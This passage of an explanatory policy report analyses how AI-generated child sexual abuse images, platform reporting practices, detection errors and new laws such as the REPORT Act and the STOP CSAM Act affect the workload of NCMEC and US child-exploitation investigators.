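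Growth then accelerated. The IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it counted in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). At that pace, it would find nearly three times as many images in 2026 as in 2025. The 2025 figure was published earlier as 4,586, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. The IWF's numbers are much smaller than NCMEC's because it does not receive the reports that US law requires of platforms, and they depend on where its analysts look. But Amazon's false alarms could not have inflated them, since an analyst must confirm what an image shows before the IWF counts it.

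## How much has AI added to the load on NCMEC and investigators?

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. The total fell by about 40% from 2023 to 2025, while AI-related reports multiplied. But the workload of NCMEC and the police did not fall by as much, and AI is only one of the reasons.

### Why the total fell

Much of the fall comes from a change in how platforms report. In 2024 NCMEC began letting large platforms "bundle" related reports (NCMEC, 2025). If thousands of users share the same meme, the platform can now send one report, or a few, covering every user and incident. *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety*, by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child safety technology, puts the number of separate incidents in 2024 at 29.2 million. If each report in 2023 concerned a single incident, bundling accounts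 for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop in reports.

NCMEC attributed the rest of the fall to some platforms sending fewer reports and to the spread of end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading its users' messages. It gave no figure for either. If NCMEC is right, police are hearing about a smaller share of the crimes, and the lower total is not evidence that there are fewer of them. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that the number of reports represents "only a level of reporting" and does not measure how common a crime is.

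Bundling probably saved investigators little time, because it mainly removed repeated reports of viral images, which NCMEC could often already group or forward as low priority. Meanwhile, the number of reports reaching US police seems to have risen sharply. The Office of Justice Programs counted 908,762 reports to the 61 ICAC task forces in 2023, or about 15,000 each. In 2025 NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual US states, which would be about 31,000 per task force. The two counts may not cover quite the same reports, since NCMEC also makes reports available to other agencies.

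### Images that nobody has marked as synthetic

Investigators spend more time on an AI-generated image if they don't know it is AI-generated. In May 2025 Grossman and Pfefferkorn published a second Stanford study, based on 52 interviews, that looked at whether platforms tell them. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover but do not systematically try to determine whether it is AI-generated, which leaves that work to NCMEC and the police.

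Pfefferkorn (2025), in Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, writes that platforms were generally confident they could detect AI-generated CSAM, and most interviewees thought the material they saw still had obvious signs of being synthetic. But the reporting form doesn't require platforms to say whether a file is AI-generated, and moderators with a long queue have little reason to spend more time on a file they have already decided to report. Some platforms also don't want their staff to look at traumatic images for longer than necessary. Others fear that they will mark a photograph of a real child as AI-generated and that police will then put the case aside.

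Police most need to know whether a real child is involved, and they may not learn that from a correct "AI-generated" label. One platform employee said it was extremely difficult to determine whether an AI-generated image was entirely synthetic or based on a real child's likeness. Officers may therefore still have to look for a child even when they know that software made the image.

Platform staff interviewed for *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) believed that AI-generated CSAM was rare on their services, but they were a small group and their views are no longer recent. The researchers interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly people they already knew or could reach through public contact details. Eight were platform employees, six were current or former police officers and three were NCMEC employees. Many of the others were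 interviewed about schools, the study's other subject. The IWF has since recorded faster growth in AI-generated images, although this year it still described them as a comparatively small part of its analysts' work.

NCMEC's own figures also suggest that the number of AI-generated files is manageable. Over three years, its staff classed 158,000 files as AI-generated, most of which platforms had not marked as such. That is about 144 a day, compared with the 40,000 files a day that NCMEC labelled in 2025. An AI-generated image may take longer to assess than a typical file, but such images would dominate analysts' work only if they took far longer.

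The extra work for police is harder to estimate because nobody appears to have measured it. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told NBC News for *The AI child exploitation crisis is here* that officers "may be spending days looking for someone who doesn't exist", but described this as a fear. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that checking whether images are real delays the response to children who are being abused and adds to the strain on forensic units. They give no figures, and the sources they cite for this claim date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the growth in AI-related reports. Both effects are plausible, but it's unclear whether they take up an hour of a typical task force's time each month or the full-time work of several officers.

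Few of the reports become court cases. NBC News found 36 state and federal prosecutions over three years that involved or mentioned AI-generated CSAM. Michael Prado of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency that investigates these crimes, told NBC News that half a million AI-related reports in six months would never lead to as many investigations, partly because several reports may concern one person. Most of those reports also came from Amazon's scans of training data, so there was much less to investigate than the total would suggest. Cases take time to reach court, and more will follow from reports already made.

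Pfefferkorn, who had reviewed more than 60 cases involving AI-generated CSAM, told NBC News that most people caught with it also had CSAM of real children. Police would have had reason to investigate these people anyway. In these cases, AI adds the work of separating the synthetic images from the real ones, which may show a child who needs help.

### Reports that don't say where the user is

Some AI companies have sent NCMEC reports that are of little use. Across the technology industry, more than 10% of reports in 2025, or over 2.1 million, contained too little information to determine where the offence took place. NCMEC can show such reports to federal law enforcement but can't refer them to local police.

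NCMEC listed 12 companies for which more than half of reports lacked a location, leaving out any company that had made fewer than 100 reports. The list includes four AI businesses (Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI), as well as Zoom, Grindr and the file storage company Box. Amazon's 1.1 million reports from training data could make up as much as half of the industry's reports without a location. The list doesn't give each company's numbers, so it doesn't distinguish a company with a few hundred such reports from one with more than a million.

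NCMEC wrote to Pfefferkorn about Amazon's reports, "They choose not to give detail." Pfefferkorn noted that the reporting system also lacks a specific field for the identifier of the known image that a file matched. The problem extends well beyond AI companies. Senator Grassley is investigating eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, that submitted about 17 million reports, many without essential details, according to ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI*.

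A report that nobody can act on takes up NCMEC's time but relatively little of a local detective's, because it usually doesn't reach one. The greater harm may be that police never find a child who needed help. NCMEC saw "significant reporting improvements" from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI in the first months of 2026, which allowed it to make more useful referrals or ask hosting companies to remove material. Better reports will probably give the police more work, at least at first, and may already explain part of the jump in Georgia's figures for early 2026.

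### AI that looks for abuse

Platforms also use AI to detect abuse, and its mistakes create work unrelated to AI-generated images. In February 2026, ICAC officers giving evidence in New Mexico's case against Meta complained of "junk" tips from automated moderation. A classifier may flag an ordinary family photograph by mistake, and the resulting report won't count as AI-related unless it has some other link to generative AI.

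Officers can describe the tips that waste their time, but their experience doesn't show what share of a platform's reports is useless. Platforms tend to report when in doubt. "All companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something," one platform employee told the Stanford researchers, according to Pfefferkorn. Turning off the classifiers would not be sensible, because they also find new abuse images.

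Even a low error rate would produce many useless reports. If 1% of the 17 million reports from the companies in Grassley's inquiry were mistakes, 170,000 reports would be useless, which is more than the number of files NCMEC classed as AI-generated in three years. The 1% is hypothetical, and no public figure shows the real rate. But detection software could plausibly be taking up more of investigators' time than image generators are, and the published count of AI-related reports would not show it.

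### The new reporting duties

The REPORT Act has probably added more work than generative AI has. Since 2024 it has required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or abduction. NCMEC received 1.4 million enticement reports in 2025, 158% more than in 2024. Trafficking reports rose by 323% in 2025, after rising by 55% in 2024.

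The percentage for trafficking is larger, but enticement accounts for far more reports. When NCMEC published its first look at the 2025 data, it had received just over 300,000 trafficking reports in the CyberTipline's entire history. Enticement reports grew by about 860,000 in one year. AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon grew by at most about 364,000. Even if all of those additional reports concerned enticement, AI would explain less than half of the increase in enticement reports.

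This change is hard to see in the overall total, which rose by only 800,000 between 2024 and 2025. Enticement reports and Amazon's reports together rose by about 1.9 million, so other reports must have fallen by more than a million. Reports about conversations replaced some of the older work of NCMEC and the police, and these can be slow to assess. Hash matching can recognise a known image within a chat, but someone may still have to read the messages to judge whether a child is in danger. More than 800 of the enticement reports in 2025 involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child, and more than 80,000 concerned sextortion.

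A new legal duty can raise the number of reports without any increase in crime. NCMEC calls the trafficking figures a direct result of the Act and thinks they now give a more realistic picture of how many children are affected. The cause of the rise in enticement reports is less clear. Reports of financial sextortion, in which the blackmailer typically wants money, rose by 37% to an average of 137 a day. Enticement reports as a whole rose much more, which is consistent with the law having caused much of the growth. The increase in financial sextortion reports is still substantial, and NCMEC has linked the crime to at least three dozen suicides of teenage boys.

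Some enticement cases also involve AI. NCMEC has seen offenders blackmail children with AI-generated images after the children refused to send real ones. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thorn and NCMEC in which 11% of financial sextortion reports with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child. A platform that knows only about the threatening messages may not realise AI was involved, so the count of AI-related reports probably misses some of these cases.

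### Why police can't set AI-related reports aside

Many AI-related reports concern real children, which is the main argument against an overworked task force giving these reports the lowest priority. NCMEC counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. An altered picture may be the first sign police get that this person is a danger to the child.

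The number is small compared with the roughly 400,000 AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon in 2025. But it includes only children whom someone identified, and many reports lacked the information needed to find anyone. Ignoring these reports would also do little to reduce the workload, since they made up only about 2% of the CyberTipline's total. NCMEC does not rank the harm by how an offender made the image. Kathryn Rifenbark, the CyberTipline's director, told NBC News that for the victim "the harm is going to be the same".

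It would make more sense to sort AI-related reports by whether they point to a real child or a person with access to one, but platforms often leave out the user and file details needed to do that. In Senate testimony for NCMEC, DeLaune (2025) asked Congress to require "timely, substantive reports".

### What the STOP CSAM Act would change

The STOP CSAM Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would require some of those details. Under the 2025 version, a platform would have to indicate whether each reported file was made wholly or partly with AI, if that information was reasonably available. The government could fine a platform $50,000 to $250,000 for knowingly omitting required information or submitting materially false information.

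Pfefferkorn wants platforms to label AI-generated CSAM but argues that this clause would produce poor labels. The clause covers images made or altered with any "software" or other "technological means", which could include a photograph that has only been brightened or flipped. A platform might then tick the same box for a slightly edited picture of a child who is currently being abused and for a picture of a child who does not exist, so police could not use the box to decide which report to investigate first.

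The fines could make matters worse. A platform might be fined for failing to mark an AI-generated image, or for marking a real photograph as AI-generated. The penalties apply only to knowing violations, so an honest mistake should not lead to a fine, but Pfefferkorn expects that even a successful defense would be expensive. Platforms might therefore tick the AI-generated box more often and add a disclaimer that nobody should rely on the label. It is also unclear how the rule would apply to reports that software submits without anyone seeing the file, or how much work it would create for a small platform that reports a few files a year by hand.

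These objections concern the wording more than the idea of compulsory labels. Separate boxes for ordinary edits, AI-altered images of real children and apparently synthetic images would address the first, particularly if platforms could also answer "unknown". Pfefferkorn recommends that platforms explain to NCMEC how they decide whether a file is AI-generated, which would help analysts judge how much to trust each company's labels.

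Public debate about the bill has centred on another part, which would let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host CSAM. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, opposes it for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that fears companies would weaken encryption to avoid lawsuits. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the bill says a court could not hold a company liable solely for using encryption. If companies did start scanning private messages, the CyberTipline would receive more reports, and NCMEC and the police would need staff to handle them.

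The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act in June 2025. Durbin tried to pass it without a recorded vote that December, but Senator Ron Wyden objected, according to Durbin's office (*Durbin Calls On Congress To Pass His Bill*, 2025). In July 2026 Hawley's office announced that he had got the bill into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (*Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The version in that package still includes penalties for certain platforms that fail to report, according to Mollenkamp (*Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). The House passed a defence bill without the part on lawsuits. By 5 December negotiators had not published the final text, and Mullin expected a vote the following week.
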